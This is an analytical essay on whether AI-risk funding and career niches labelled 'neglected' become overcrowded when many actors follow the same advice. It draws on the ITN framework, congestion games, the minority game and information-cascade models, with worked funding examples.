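# Crowding into AI risk niches that have been declared neglected

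## The neglectedness rule and what counts as crowding

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI can put their money or careers into many areas, such as research on what happens inside neural networks, the security of AI companies' own systems, agreements between governments, and whether AI systems have welfare. A niche is an area that someone can fund or staff separately. Many of the people who choose among these niches come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement tends to favour problems that few others work on, which it calls "neglected", as opposed to "crowded".

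If several hundred people read the same list of neglected niches and act on it in the same year, the niches stop being neglected, but the list may well keep circulating. Crowding, in the strict sense, means that more resources enter a niche than would be best given the alternatives. In AI risk, this could happen for reasons unrelated to the label "neglected", or it could happen because of the label and still do very little harm.

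### Where the rule came from

The rule began as advice for one donor. In the early 2010s GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, ran a project called GiveWell Labs to look for giving opportunities beyond the well-tested health charities it was known for. Karnofsky (2012), in *Strategic cause selection*, complained that foundations plan their grants carefully but pick their causes "from the heart". His list of what makes a good cause, which Open Philanthropy later posted on its site, included a shortage of other strong philanthropists. His example was a donor who stayed out of global health because the Gates Foundation had probably found the best opportunities already. Karnofsky thought this reasoning was partly right, but he also argued that excellent results from existing funders are a sign of room for more.

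A year later, the test had become a standing question: "Who else is working on it?" In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) said GiveWell Labs was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability. He was writing first for a single foundation, Good Ventures, but expected other philanthropists to join in later. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

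The version with numbers came from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with social impact. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, worked it out in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework* (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness). It has three ratios:

- importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved;
- tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources;
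- neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra dollar or person brings.

Multiply them and the middle units cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar or person. That is the quantity a donor actually wants.

The last ratio reflects diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that people take the best opportunities first, so latecomers find worse ones. Work on a little-explored problem can also reveal that it is easier than anyone thought. The accompanying scoring table gives a problem 10 points for neglectedness if it receives $1 million a year and 6 points if it receives $100 million, with every two points standing for a factor of ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*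 points out that the neglectedness scale covers six orders of magnitude and the tractability scale only four. The amount other people spend on a problem can therefore move it a long way up or down the ranking.

### The formula, and whom it suits

Suppose that the total value of work in a niche is

V(x) = S · ln(x),

where x is the money already in the niche and S is a constant that combines how much the problem matters with how readily it yields to effort. Under this curve every doubling of x adds the same amount of value, about 0.69 S, whether the doubling is from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The slope of the curve is the marginal value, the good that the next dollar does:

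dV/dx = S / x.

The 1/x is the neglectedness term. It differs from average value, so another dollar can add little even in a niche with an excellent record.

The case for a logarithm is reasonable but not conclusive. Cotton-Barratt argued for it by modelling a field as many separate problems of varying difficulty, and later found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources of science grow exponentially, which is the pattern a logarithm would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt expected the law to fail at the very start and very end of a field, and he cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which a square root fits young fields better than a logarithm does. (That work counts first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure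 of progress.) This matters for AI risk because most of its niches are young. With a square root, the marginal value falls as 1/√x, so a niche with a hundredth of the money offers ten times as much per dollar, rather than the hundred times a logarithm implies.

This example uses the logarithm anyway, for two niches with the same S. Niche A has $100 million and niche B has $1 million. A donor with $100,000 adds S · ln(1.1), or about 0.095 S, by giving to B, and about 0.001 S by giving to A. The gift to B adds roughly 95 times as much, so the donor is right to choose B, provided that other donors don't change their giving.

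If 2,000 such donors do the same calculation at the same time, they all find the factor of 95 and give to B, which ends up with $201 million. The next dollar there is then worth half as much as the next dollar in A. The donors' arithmetic is correct, but each treated x as fixed when it depended partly on what the other 1,999 were about to do. The formula S/x is sound advice for one actor whose gift is small relative to x and who can take everyone else's spending as fixed, but not for a group.

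A niche can grow a lot without becoming crowded. If only 500 donors had come in the same example, B would have grown from $1 million to $51 million, and its next dollar would still have been worth about twice as much as the next dollar in A. The point at which B becomes crowded depends on S as well as on money. Marginal values are equal when each niche's funding is proportional to its S, so if B mattered a tenth as much as A, it would be crowded above $10 million.

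80,000 Hours knows about this limit. Its framework page recommends that a large group working together spread out over several problems and ask what allocation of people would be ideal. 80,000 Hours has also argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that the more people a community has, the more reason they have to spread out. But in its introductory advice, *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* tells its many readers that "as individuals" the best they can do is find the biggest gaps and help fill them.

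### Money that has not arrived yet

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes ways a count of present resources can mislead. One of them, potential future contributions, is central to crowding. If a niche has $1 million today and will receive another $19 million whatever the donor does, the relevant x is closer to 20 than to 1, and using today's figure in S/x overstates the value of a gift about twentyfold.

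That correction can be too harsh, because money can be worth more when it comes early. As Cotton-Barratt noted, someone will eventually do much of the research that nobody is doing now, so the value of doing it now is in having the result sooner. That could be worth a good deal if very capable AI systems are only a few years away, but it is a smaller claim than the one implied by using today's figure in S/x.

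Published definitions of neglectedness differ on whether to count current or future effort. 80,000 Hours counts the people or dollars *currently* going to a problem, and concedes that its framework has no general way to handle future effort. *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* counts the effort others *will* invest. In an April 2026 essay, Feng separated two justifications for favoring neglected areas that these definitions conflate. The first is diminishing returns. The second is that a neglected area is unlikely to attract others later, so a newcomer's work won't duplicate theirs. This second justification is a forecast, and publicly calling an area neglected could make it false by drawing people in.

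### The objection that neglectedness is only a proxy

Oesterheld distinguished three meanings of "neglected". A cause can be called neglected if added resources would fund promising work, if society cares about it less than the donor does, or if few people and little money go to it. Oesterheld argued that only the first meaning matters in itself. The other two are easier to measure and serve as proxies for it, but inferring the first from them is difficult because diminishing-returns curves differ in scale and shape.

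The stand-in fails if, for example, niche C has a hundredth of A's money but a thousandth of A's S. C is then far more neglected, but its next dollar does a tenth as much good as A's. In *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?*, sbehmer (2018) argued more generally that diminishing returns do not guarantee a link between few resources and high marginal value. sbehmer also complained that people use "neglectedness" to mean "fewer resources than there should be", which assumes the conclusion. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others stay away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing research, which gets little direct money partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

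A difference in values may be one bad reason for a cause to be neglected. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that someone who cares about a cause ten times as much as society does should expect, all else equal, about ten times the impact there, because society has left undone everything it didn't consider worth doing. This is a good argument for the first person with unusual values, but it weakens with each additional rich donor who shares them.

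If neglectedness is a proxy for marginal value, it may be better to estimate marginal value directly. In *Evaluation frameworks*, Dickens (2016) thought the three factors were useful where a direct judgement is out of reach, but that many people over-apply them, since they mostly choose between interventions rather than whole causes. *Against neglectedness* likewise finds that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours replies that direct estimates are extremely hard in political advocacy, in original research and in any field with no established interventions. Most AI risk niches fit at least one of these descriptions.

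Both sides seem right about different people. A grantmaker who already has many proposals to compare can judge a new one without asking how neglected its field is. A student choosing a specialty has much less information and will rely more on the label. So if the label does cause crowding, the crowding should appear among applicants before it appears among large funders. Funders have also relaxed the rule. In *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it still prefers neglected causes, all else equal, but now gives importance significantly more weight than it used to and doesn't require a cause to be neglected.

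Anyone can also make a niche look empty under this proxy by defining it narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones and that a motivated person could exploit this. Its neglectedness score counts only direct effort. A company that studies its own models' internals to sell a better product adds to knowledge about interpretability without appearing in a tally of safety grants. 80,000 Hours intends the tractability score to correct for such indirect effort, but the label "neglected" on its own leaves that correction out.

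### Three kinds of rapid growth

A chart of money or people entering a niche can rise steeply for quite different reasons.

The niche may simply have been too small. Coefficient Giving's example is lead poisoning, which it says causes over 1.5 million deaths a year and received only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy before 2024. Its Lead Exposure Action Fund then deployed $42 million in a year. Funding at least tripled, partly because lead was labelled "neglected", but malaria and tuberculosis had been receiving about a hundred times as much as lead. In the formula, x was rising towards the level at which S/x matches the alternatives. The figures are the funder's own, but they would have to be very wrong for lead to look crowded.

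Or the niche itself may have changed. Suppose someone publishes a method that makes a line of research ten times as productive. S rises tenfold, and fifty funders read the paper and independently move into the niche. In this case x *should* rise tenfold, and if it does, the next dollar is worth what it was before, even though the funders look like a herd.

Herding is crowding that arises because actors copy one another, or follow the same signal without allowing for one another's response. Its purest form is the information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. The fifty funders would also be herding if each responded to the tenfold rise in S as though it were the only funder, and together they raised x thirtyfold. Imitation is not herding unless it leads to crowding. Coefficient Giving, for example, makes multi-year commitments partly to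 signal seriousness to other funders and draw them in, and funders who follow it into a niche that still needs them are responding as intended, not herding.

### Too much money, or too many people

A niche can have too much of one resource and too little of another, and at least two resources matter here, funding and talent. A niche is funding-saturated when the next dollar does less good there than in the funder's next-best use. It is talent-saturated when qualified entrants outnumber the mentors, posts or good problems available. For example, a niche with three experienced researchers and five eager foundations has more money than its people can use well. A niche with two hundred trained applicants and a dozen supervisors is talent-saturated, but more funding might still be very valuable there if it paid for another supervisor.

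The scoring table can hide a shortage of people. It has separate columns for annual spending and full-time staff, but tells users to take whichever score is lower. A problem with $100 million in annual spending and 100 full-time staff scores 6 on money and 8 on people, so it is recorded as a 6, though people may be what it lacks. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, worried that AI risk and biological risk were small causes that might not be able to absorb large numbers of people without the right background, himself included. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020), a post mainly about the set-up costs of starting in an empty field, cites the interview.

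The usual measure for money is room for more funding, which is how much more an organization or niche could put to good use before its marginal value falls below the funding bar. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. There is no equally settled measure for people.

### Four tests

There is also no agreed point at which a niche stops counting as neglected. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page lists a 2022 post on whether AI safety was still neglected and a 2023 post on what it would look like if it were not. Showing that herding into a niche is harmful requires evidence on four points, and growth alone is not evidence for any of them.

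1. Entry followed the label or other entrants. The timing should fit a published list, a prominent funder's move or a wave of peers better than it fits a discovery or a change in the technology. Entrants' own accounts of why they came help here, though people rarely report that they copied someone.

2. Entrants did not allow for one another. A funder who asks what others plan to give, and gives less as a result, is not herding even if the niche ends up overfull. Evidence of neglect would be forecasts that used last year's x, or applicants who had no idea how many others were applying.

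3. The marginal value fell below that of the alternatives. Falling returns are not enough, since S/x falls with every dollar. What counts is the comparison with the funder's or the researcher's next-best option, separately for money and for people.

4. The excess lasted. A niche that overfills for one grant round and empties in the next has wasted little. Multi-year grants, doctoral programmes and specialized skills all slow the exit, so an excess of people may well outlast an excess of money.

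## Models in which many funders apply the same rule at once

A worked example shows how much crowding can reduce the good that funders do. Suppose niche A holds $40 million and niche B holds $4 million, and both have the same S, so by the formula S/x a dollar added to B is initially worth ten times a dollar added to A. Ten funders have $5 million each, and they all want to do the most good in total and rely on the same outdated figures.

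### Ten funders and two niches

All ten choose B, which ends up with $54 million against A's $40 million. B's next dollar is now worth about a quarter less than A's, so B is crowded in the strict sense. The ten grants have added

S · ln(54/4) ≈ 2.603 S.

The best split would leave $47 million in each niche and add

S · ln(47/40) + S · ln(47/4) ≈ 2.625 S.

By herding into one small field, B, the ten foundations lose a little under 1% of what they could have achieved. The loss is small because the best split would have put $43 million of their $50 million in B anyway, and the other $7 million does nearly as much good there as it would in A.

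Now suppose B's S is one fifth of A's. The first new dollar is still worth twice as much in B as in A. A funder who compares whole $5 million grants also prefers B, by 0.162 to 0.118 (in units of A's S). All ten funders again choose B, adding 0.521. The best split would have put only $11.7 million of the new money into B and added 0.945, so this time they miss about 45% of the attainable gain.

| B's S relative to A's | B's next dollar relative to A's, before | Best final size of B | B's next dollar relative to A's, after the rush | Attainable gain lost |
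|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 10 times | $47.0M | 0.74 | 0.9% |
| one half | 5 times | $31.3M | 0.37 | 12% |
| one fifth | 2 times | $15.7M | 0.15 | 45% |

The loss from crowding therefore depends on how much money the niche could use well compared with how much arrives. A niche that could use only a little can still look attractive to each funder separately, and the loss is largest in the row where B's initial advantage is weakest. If B's S is a fifth of A's, ten funders who ignored neglectedness and all gave to A would have lost only 14%. When B's S is below about 31% of A's, funders do better if they all give to A than if they all give to B.

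These figures depend on the logarithm. With a square root, which may suit young fields better, B's next dollar in the one-fifth case would initially be worth only 0.63 times A's, and no funder would have rushed in. A funder with accurate spending figures can therefore still join a costly rush by assuming the wrong curve.

### The same funders, one at a time

Suppose instead that the ten funders move in turn and each sees the current totals. With equal S, the first seven grants bring B to $39 million, which is still less than A's $40 million, so the eighth funder also chooses B. B now has $44 million, so the ninth chooses A, which rises to $45 million, and the tenth chooses B. The final totals are $45 million for A and $49 million for B, the best split that grants of $5 million allow.

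In the one-fifth case the improvement is much larger. If each funder compares what its whole grant would add, the first and fifth choose B, the other eight choose A, and the loss drops from 45% to about 0.2%. The funders have the same values, budgets and rule as before, and the only change is that each knows about the grants already made.

Public records usually don't show everything that other funders have already committed, because a funder can commit money long before anyone else hears of it. If the ten funders decide within the same few months, they are in effect moving at once, even if they announce their decisions one after another. When funders do take turns, later ones can also treat earlier choices as evidence about S, which can lead to copying.

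### Congestion games

Economists call situations like this congestion games. Each player picks from a common set of facilities, such as roads, and the payoff from a facility depends on how many others use it. Rosenthal (1973) proved in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* that every such game has at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no player randomizes and none would gain by changing only their own choice.

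For any arrangement of players, we can calculate a number that rises whenever a player moves to a better facility, by exactly what that player gains. There are only finitely many arrangements, so the number can't keep rising and the moves must stop. When all the funders want the same thing, as in the two-niche example, the total good done can serve as this number. With all ten funders in B, the total is 2.603 S. If one moves to A, it rises to 2.623 S. A second move would lower it to 2.621 S, so the moves stop with nine funders in B and one in A.

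But any of the ten funders could be the one in A, so there are ten such equilibria, and the spending figures don't show which funder should move. Kets (2007) observed in *The minority game* that players in a congestion game need to coordinate in order to differ, which seems harder than coordinating on the same action. If all commuters believe the others will take road A, nobody takes it, and the belief turns out false. Similarly, two funders with the same information and values will reason their way to the same niche, however careful they are.

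An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome when people care about their own success as well as the total good, as researchers who want credit do. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists deciding whether to leave their usual work and race to solve a big problem. Whoever solves it first takes the whole prize, and everyone who enters pays a fixed cost to learn the techniques or equip a laboratory. In one example, the prize is 20 and the entry cost is 4. Alice has 10 units of "scientific capital" (skill and resources), Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob both enter, they can expect to gain 6 and 1 respectively, after subtracting what they lose by neglecting their other work. Carol would then lose about 0.8 by joining them, so she stays out. If Alice and Carol enter first, Bob stays out. Both outcomes are equilibria, but Bergstrom and colleagues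 consider Alice and Bob the more plausible pair because Carol would lose more than Bob by entering mistakenly.

Whether two entrants are too many depends on how urgent the problem is. In the basic version of the model, delay does society no harm. Alice would solve the problem eventually, so Bob's entry only adds another 4 in set-up costs. But Bob also shortens the expected wait from 0.5 to 0.33 units of time, and Carol would shorten it further to 0.26. If society loses more than 24 per unit of delay, Bob's entry is worthwhile. Above 57, Carol's is too, and self-interest brings in too few people rather than too many. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years should therefore tolerate more duplicated effort than someone who expects it in fifty years.

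Changing how credit is assigned can change which projects researchers choose. Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, found that two apparent faults of science, excess credit for certain questions and for certain researchers, can each raise a community's total output by distributing people better across projects. Bergstrom and colleagues point out that the credit system can't always be adjusted finely enough to produce the best allocation. Even so, a fashionable niche isn't necessarily overcrowded just because it earns its researchers more prestige than it seems to deserve.

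### A bar with room for sixty

Funders usually choose more than once, so one might expect them to learn. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, studied repeated choices of this kind with a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, without consulting one another and knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come.

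In Arthur's bar model, each of 100 people goes to the bar only if they expect it to be uncrowded, so any forecast that they all use will be wrong. In Arthur's words, "If all believe few will go, all will go." Suppose everyone expects last week's attendance to repeat, and last week 35 people came. All 100 go. The next week they all expect 100 and stay at home, and they keep alternating in this way. Average attendance is 50, which would be comfortable, but everyone who goes finds the bar packed.

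Arthur's simulated people did much better because their forecasting rules differed. He wrote several dozen rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each person a few at random. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, although individual rules kept moving in and out of use. Regular cycles didn't last, because once several people expected a crowd based on attendance three weeks earlier, they stayed home and broke the pattern.

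The result held for different kinds and numbers of rules, but Arthur said it would fail if all the rules could only predict attendance below 60, since all 100 people would then come every week. In a later commentary, *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets concluded that any steady state in this problem must involve lasting differences between people. Funders who talk to different researchers and use different methods differ in this way, but members of a movement, however intelligent, differ less if they all consult the same ranking of causes.

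Mistakes also take longer to correct in AI risk niches than in the El Farol model, where the bar empties every Thursday night. People who have trained for a specialty are slow to leave it, and a correct average over a hundred weeks helps little when each mistake lasts several years.

### The minority game and its crowded phase

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, by Challet and Zhang, simplifies Arthur's problem. In each round, an odd number of players choose side A or side B, and everyone on the less popular side gets a point. Players remember only which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight histories and 256 possible tables. Each player gets a few tables at random, keeps score of how well each would have predicted the winning side, and plays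 the one with the best record.

The total number of points measures how well the group does. If 1,001 players split 500 to 501, 500 of them score, but if they split 1 to 1,000, only one does. In Challet and Zhang's simulations, the split swung around the halfway mark, and the swings were smaller when players had longer memories. Although the players were entirely selfish, they partly avoided crowding onto the same side.

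Savit, Manuca and Riolo's *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* reports simulations of the minority game with 101 players, two strategies each and different lengths of memory. The number of players choosing each side varied least with a memory of six rounds, when the group did better than if everyone had tossed a coin. In the crowded phase, where memories are much shorter and too many players share too few strategies, the group did far worse than coin-tossing, and no individual could win more than half the time.

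Savit and colleagues explain what goes wrong. When a particular recent history first comes up, the players have no record to go on and split about evenly. If side B wins, every table that gave "B" for this history gains a point. The next time the history comes up, players with at least one such table tend to use it. Each player has two random tables, so about three quarters of players have at least one that gave "B." About 75 of the 101 players therefore choose B and lose. The tables that gave "A" then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the cycle starts over. In a bad round only about 25 players win, compared with about 46 on average if everyone tossed a coin.

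Crowding can occur even when there are many possible tables, because many of them lead to nearly the same choices. Kets explains that strategies really differ only if they lead to opposite or unrelated choices, and there are far fewer of those. Crowding begins when players outnumber the possible recent histories by about two or three to one. A hundred funders with a hundred private spreadsheets could be in the crowded phase if every spreadsheet divides by last year's spending.

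Challet and Zhang periodically replaced the worst player with a clone of the best. When the clones were exact, the population filled up with copies of a single player and the waste became very large, because the players lost the variety that had led them to choose differently. When they also gave each clone one new strategy, the swings shrank.

The model shows that sensible people who each follow a rule with a good record can do worse as a group than people who choose at random. It doesn't show how much AI safety funders lose that way. The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds or more, whereas a funder may have one budget a year. The payoff is also all or nothing, so a side with 51 of 101 players scores nothing, whereas a dollar given to a niche slightly past its best size still does almost as much good as before. Savit and colleagues noted that their players never invent new strategies, and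 suspected that the crowded phase might disappear if they could. Kets adds that players in the repeated game settle into an almost even split if they allow for the effect of their own choice on the result. The model does give funders a reason not to judge a rule by how well it would have done if nobody else had used it.

### What choosing at random achieves

If identical players cannot communicate, their one fair solution is to all choose at random with the same odds. Kets gives those odds as one half in the minority game. This is the only equilibrium in which all players randomize with the same odds, meaning that no player can do better by changing their own. With N players, the typical deviation from an even split then grows with the square root of N, so it shrinks as a fraction of the group as the group grows. In the crowded phase, it grows in proportion to N.

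Each of the ten funders has to choose B with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between the two niches when all ten are randomizing. With equal S, that probability is about 90%, which roughly halves the loss from the rush, already under 1%. If B's S is a fifth of A's, the probability is only about 25%. Two or three funders then choose B on average, and the expected loss falls from 45% to about 3% without any communication between funders.

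Hardly any foundation would tell its board that it had chosen a cause at random. The right odds also depend on how many other funders there are and how much they have to give, which a lone funder may not know. At the equilibrium, each funder is indifferent between the niches, so it has no positive reason to keep to the odds. Kets points out that players who try to outguess the rest will start looking for patterns in what others do, and that this search leads to the crowded phase.

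Ordinary disagreement may help keep funders from crowding into the same niche. In the versions of the minority game that Kets reviews, players who sometimes depart from their best-scoring strategy reduce the swings in the crowded phase, because the noise dampens overreaction. Funders who judge S differently, or who respond slowly to a new ranking, may likewise spread out without meaning to. If so, a movement that works hard to agree on a single list of priorities could lose this benefit.

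### When each entrant makes the next more valuable

In all these models, each new entrant adds less value than the one before. There is a good case that in new fields each entrant often adds more, and that the main danger is too few entrants.

When saulius found animal problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, he at first counted their neglect entirely in their favour. He later saw that it was also a drawback, because whoever starts has to build up the knowledge from nothing, hire beginners with nobody to teach them, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. A donor to a well-known intervention can fund an organization that already knows how to do it. In *saulius's Quick takes*, he has since called wild animal welfare too neglected for a huge impact right away, partly because nobody yet knows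 which intermediate goals would help wild animals. Work on farmed animals already has such goals, for example specific welfare reforms.

The usual formula works badly for niches with little or no funding. *Against neglectedness* points out that the percentage increase in resources is undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, because calculating it means dividing by zero. For a niche with almost no money, S/x gives an enormous value to the next dollar, even though at that stage the dollar may go on recruitment and false starts.

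This can matter a lot when a niche has a funding threshold. In the equal-S example, with A at $40 million and B at $4 million, B might yield nothing until it has $15 million in total, perhaps because it needs a laboratory and a full team, and follow the same curve as before above that amount. A funder who gives $5 million alone would then bring B to $9 million and achieve nothing, while the same grant would have added 0.118 S in A. A second $5 million grant would bring B to $14 million, still below the threshold. A third would bring it to $19 million, and the three grants together would add 1.558 S.

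No funder has a reason to be the first to choose B alone, so all ten giving to A is an equilibrium. That outcome adds 0.811 S, less than a third of what they could achieve. Moving in turn worked well against crowding, but it fails here if each funder considers only what its own grant would add. The first funder sees no benefit in B and chooses A, and so does every funder after it. Randomizing can also fail. If each funder chose B with a probability of 30%, three would choose it on average, but B would still fall short of the threshold 38% of the time.

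However, the rush works if all ten funders read that B is neglected and give to it at once. B ends up with $54 million, and the funders lose less than 1% of the attainable gain, just as they did without a threshold. Because they all act on the same label, enough of them give at the same time to pass the threshold. A funder who stayed away from B because it was fashionable would be making the worse mistake.

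Later entrants may also be worth more for other reasons. Early work can reveal which problems are easy, so the next researcher starts from a better list. More money in a field can also raise the value of an extra person, so a niche with too much money may be a very good one to join. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. On that measure, raising B's funding from $4 million to $54 million with the same staff would make the next researcher nearly four times as valuable.

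Political work gains momentum as more people join. A large demonstration is harder to ignore than a small one, and each new member of a coalition may make it easier to recruit the next. Advocates of popular causes cite the abolition of slavery, which came through mass campaigns and broad alliances rather than a few people working where nobody else did. The same could be true of campaigns for AI legislation. But momentum alone doesn't tell a donor where to give, since one more marcher probably adds less to a march of a million than to a march of a hundred.

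*Against neglectedness* makes the more sweeping claim that diminishing returns hardly matter for "clustered value problems", which yield little or nothing until someone completes the whole solution. Its examples include eliminating a disease, developing a vaccine and, on some views, making advanced AI safe. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, every hour is equally necessary. This seems right when people know roughly how much work is needed, but usually they don't. If the solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, the chance that the next dollar completes it falls in proportion to 1/x, where x is the amount already spent. Expected returns then follow the logarithmic curve again, even though all the value comes at the end.

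A field's set-up costs are also mostly one-off, so increasing returns should give way to the usual diminishing ones as it grows. But a field may never grow that much. A company with increasing returns can expand, lower its prices and take customers from its rivals until its returns begin to diminish. A charity with increasing returns grows only if donors notice, and a new field may have no results to show them. saulius himself called set-up costs a minor argument against new causes, and said the value of learning how promising a cause is could outweigh them. He saw them mainly as a reason not to start too many causes at once.

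### Which case a niche falls into

Whether more entrants would help a niche or crowd it depends more on whether the niche is already set up than on how much has been spent on it. If it has an organization that can hire, a few people able to train others and some results to build on, it is probably past any threshold. A new niche may also be able to use what a neighbouring field already has. When a commenter asked whether animal advocates' existing skills would carry over to baitfish, saulius thought that skills in legislative work would but that those in campaigns against companies mostly wouldn't. Similarly, a technical AI niche that uses ordinary machine-learning skills should need less setting up than one that depends on new hardware or on access to government.

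Whether a niche is worth funding also depends on the size of the gift. One commenter on saulius's post proposed measuring neglectedness by the effect of an investment of a given size, rather than the effect of one extra dollar or person. A $500,000 donor and a $50 million foundation can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same empty niche, because only the foundation can pay for the whole set-up, while the small donor needs some assurance that others will follow.

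Past the threshold, the danger of crowding depends on how much more money the niche can use well, compared with how much is likely to arrive before anyone sees the new totals. A $50 million rush would cause little loss in a niche that could use another $43 million, but a larger loss in one that could use only $12 million.

Some niches can suffer from both too few entrants and too many. If B has a fifth of A's S and the $15 million threshold, the funders lose about 14% of the attainable gain when none of them enters. If two enter, their $10 million achieves nothing and the loss is about 27%. If all ten enter, it is 45%. The loss is smallest when three enter, and only slightly larger when four do. Calling a small niche with high set-up costs "neglected" is accurate but nearly useless as advice, because each funder needs to know whether it would be the second, third or tenth to enter.

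## Models in which entrants follow one another

A funder who sees that three others have entered a niche learns that there is less room left in it, and also that three people who may know something thought it was worth entering. Congestion games cover only the loss of room, while another group of models covers what people learn from one another's choices when nobody is sure how good a niche is.

### Copying after two matching choices

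*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one piece of private evidence about it and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose funders choose in turn between niches A and B, and each one's evidence points to the better niche 70% of the time. The first funder has evidence for B and chooses it. If the second funder's evidence also favours B, he chooses B too. If it favours A, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we assume he follows his own and chooses A.

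The third funder therefore knows that two choices of B mean two pieces of evidence for B. Even if her own evidence favours A, B is still ahead by one piece and has a 70% chance of being better, so she chooses B. She would have chosen B whatever her evidence was, so nobody can learn anything from her choice. Every later funder is in the same position and also chooses B.

The first two funders are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the third. The share of cascades that settle on the worse niche is therefore 0.09/0.58, or about 15%. A funder acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so each follower is right to copy. But if the first 100 funders had all published their evidence, the chance that most of it favored the worse niche would have been less than one in a thousand.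 In a cascade, nearly all of that evidence goes unused, and the chance that no cascade has started after ten funders is about 1%.

The rule for breaking ties matters a good deal. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin, so two matching choices may rest on only one piece of evidence. Under this rule, about 25% of cascades are wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research, that a little overconfidence can help. Someone who slightly overrates their own evidence follows it instead of tossing a coin, so later people can learn more from the choice.

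A cascade can also keep people out. The survey cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Similarly, if the first two funders turned a niche down, fifty more may have done the same without using their own evidence, so their refusals add no information. This supports the neglectedness rule, which works best when others have stayed away for bad reasons, but only weakly, because with these numbers about 85% of the niches that funders reject in this way are the worse choice.

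Cascades form less easily when people can choose how much to commit. A funder can give $50,000 or $5 million, and the amount partly reveals the funder's confidence. According to the survey, if slightly different evidence always leads to a slightly different choice, later people can keep learning from earlier choices and no cascade starts. A researcher usually takes one job or another, which reveals much less, so cascades seem more likely among applicants than among funders.

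Abhijit Banerjee's model, also from 1992, is an exception. People in it can choose any point on a line, but only one point earns a return. Anyone who moves even slightly away from an earlier person's choice gets nothing if that person was right, so people copy the choice exactly. Funders who believe one niche matters far more than all the others are in a similar position.

### A public statement that a niche is promising

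Suppose that before anyone chooses, a respected organization announces that B is neglected and promising, and that its announcements are right 71% of the time, slightly more often than any one funder's evidence. The first funder follows the announcement even if his own evidence favours A, and so does everyone after him. They are all wrong 29% of the time, whereas without the announcement late entrants would be wrong only about 15% of the time. The first two funders gain slightly from the announcement, and everyone from the third onwards loses. Late entrants benefit only if such announcements are right more than about 85% of the time.

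Bikhchandani and colleagues warned in 1992 that early, uncertain health news could do harm in this way. Their example was oat bran, which became popular after reports that it lowered cholesterol. A study contradicted the reports and ended the craze, but a later one suggested that oat bran was moderately effective. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority to limit such influence.

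A published ranking of niches may be more accurate than the 71% announcement. If it pools the judgement of fifty well-informed people, it could easily be right more than 85% of the time, and it usually comes with reasons readers can check. But a ranking that mainly repeats an earlier one adds little evidence, even though it looks like independent support.

Calling a niche neglected implies that it is promising and that few people are in it. In these models, the value of a choice doesn't depend on how many others make it, so only the claim that the niche is promising can start a cascade. The claim that few people are in it can stop being true as people act on it.

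Because a long cascade rests on so little evidence, a little news can end it. Even if a hundred people had followed the first announcement, one contrary announcement that was just as reliable would lead the next funder to rely on her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in a New Mexico village where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The example fits imperfectly because people who have eaten the corn know more than they could learn by watching their neighbours plant it.

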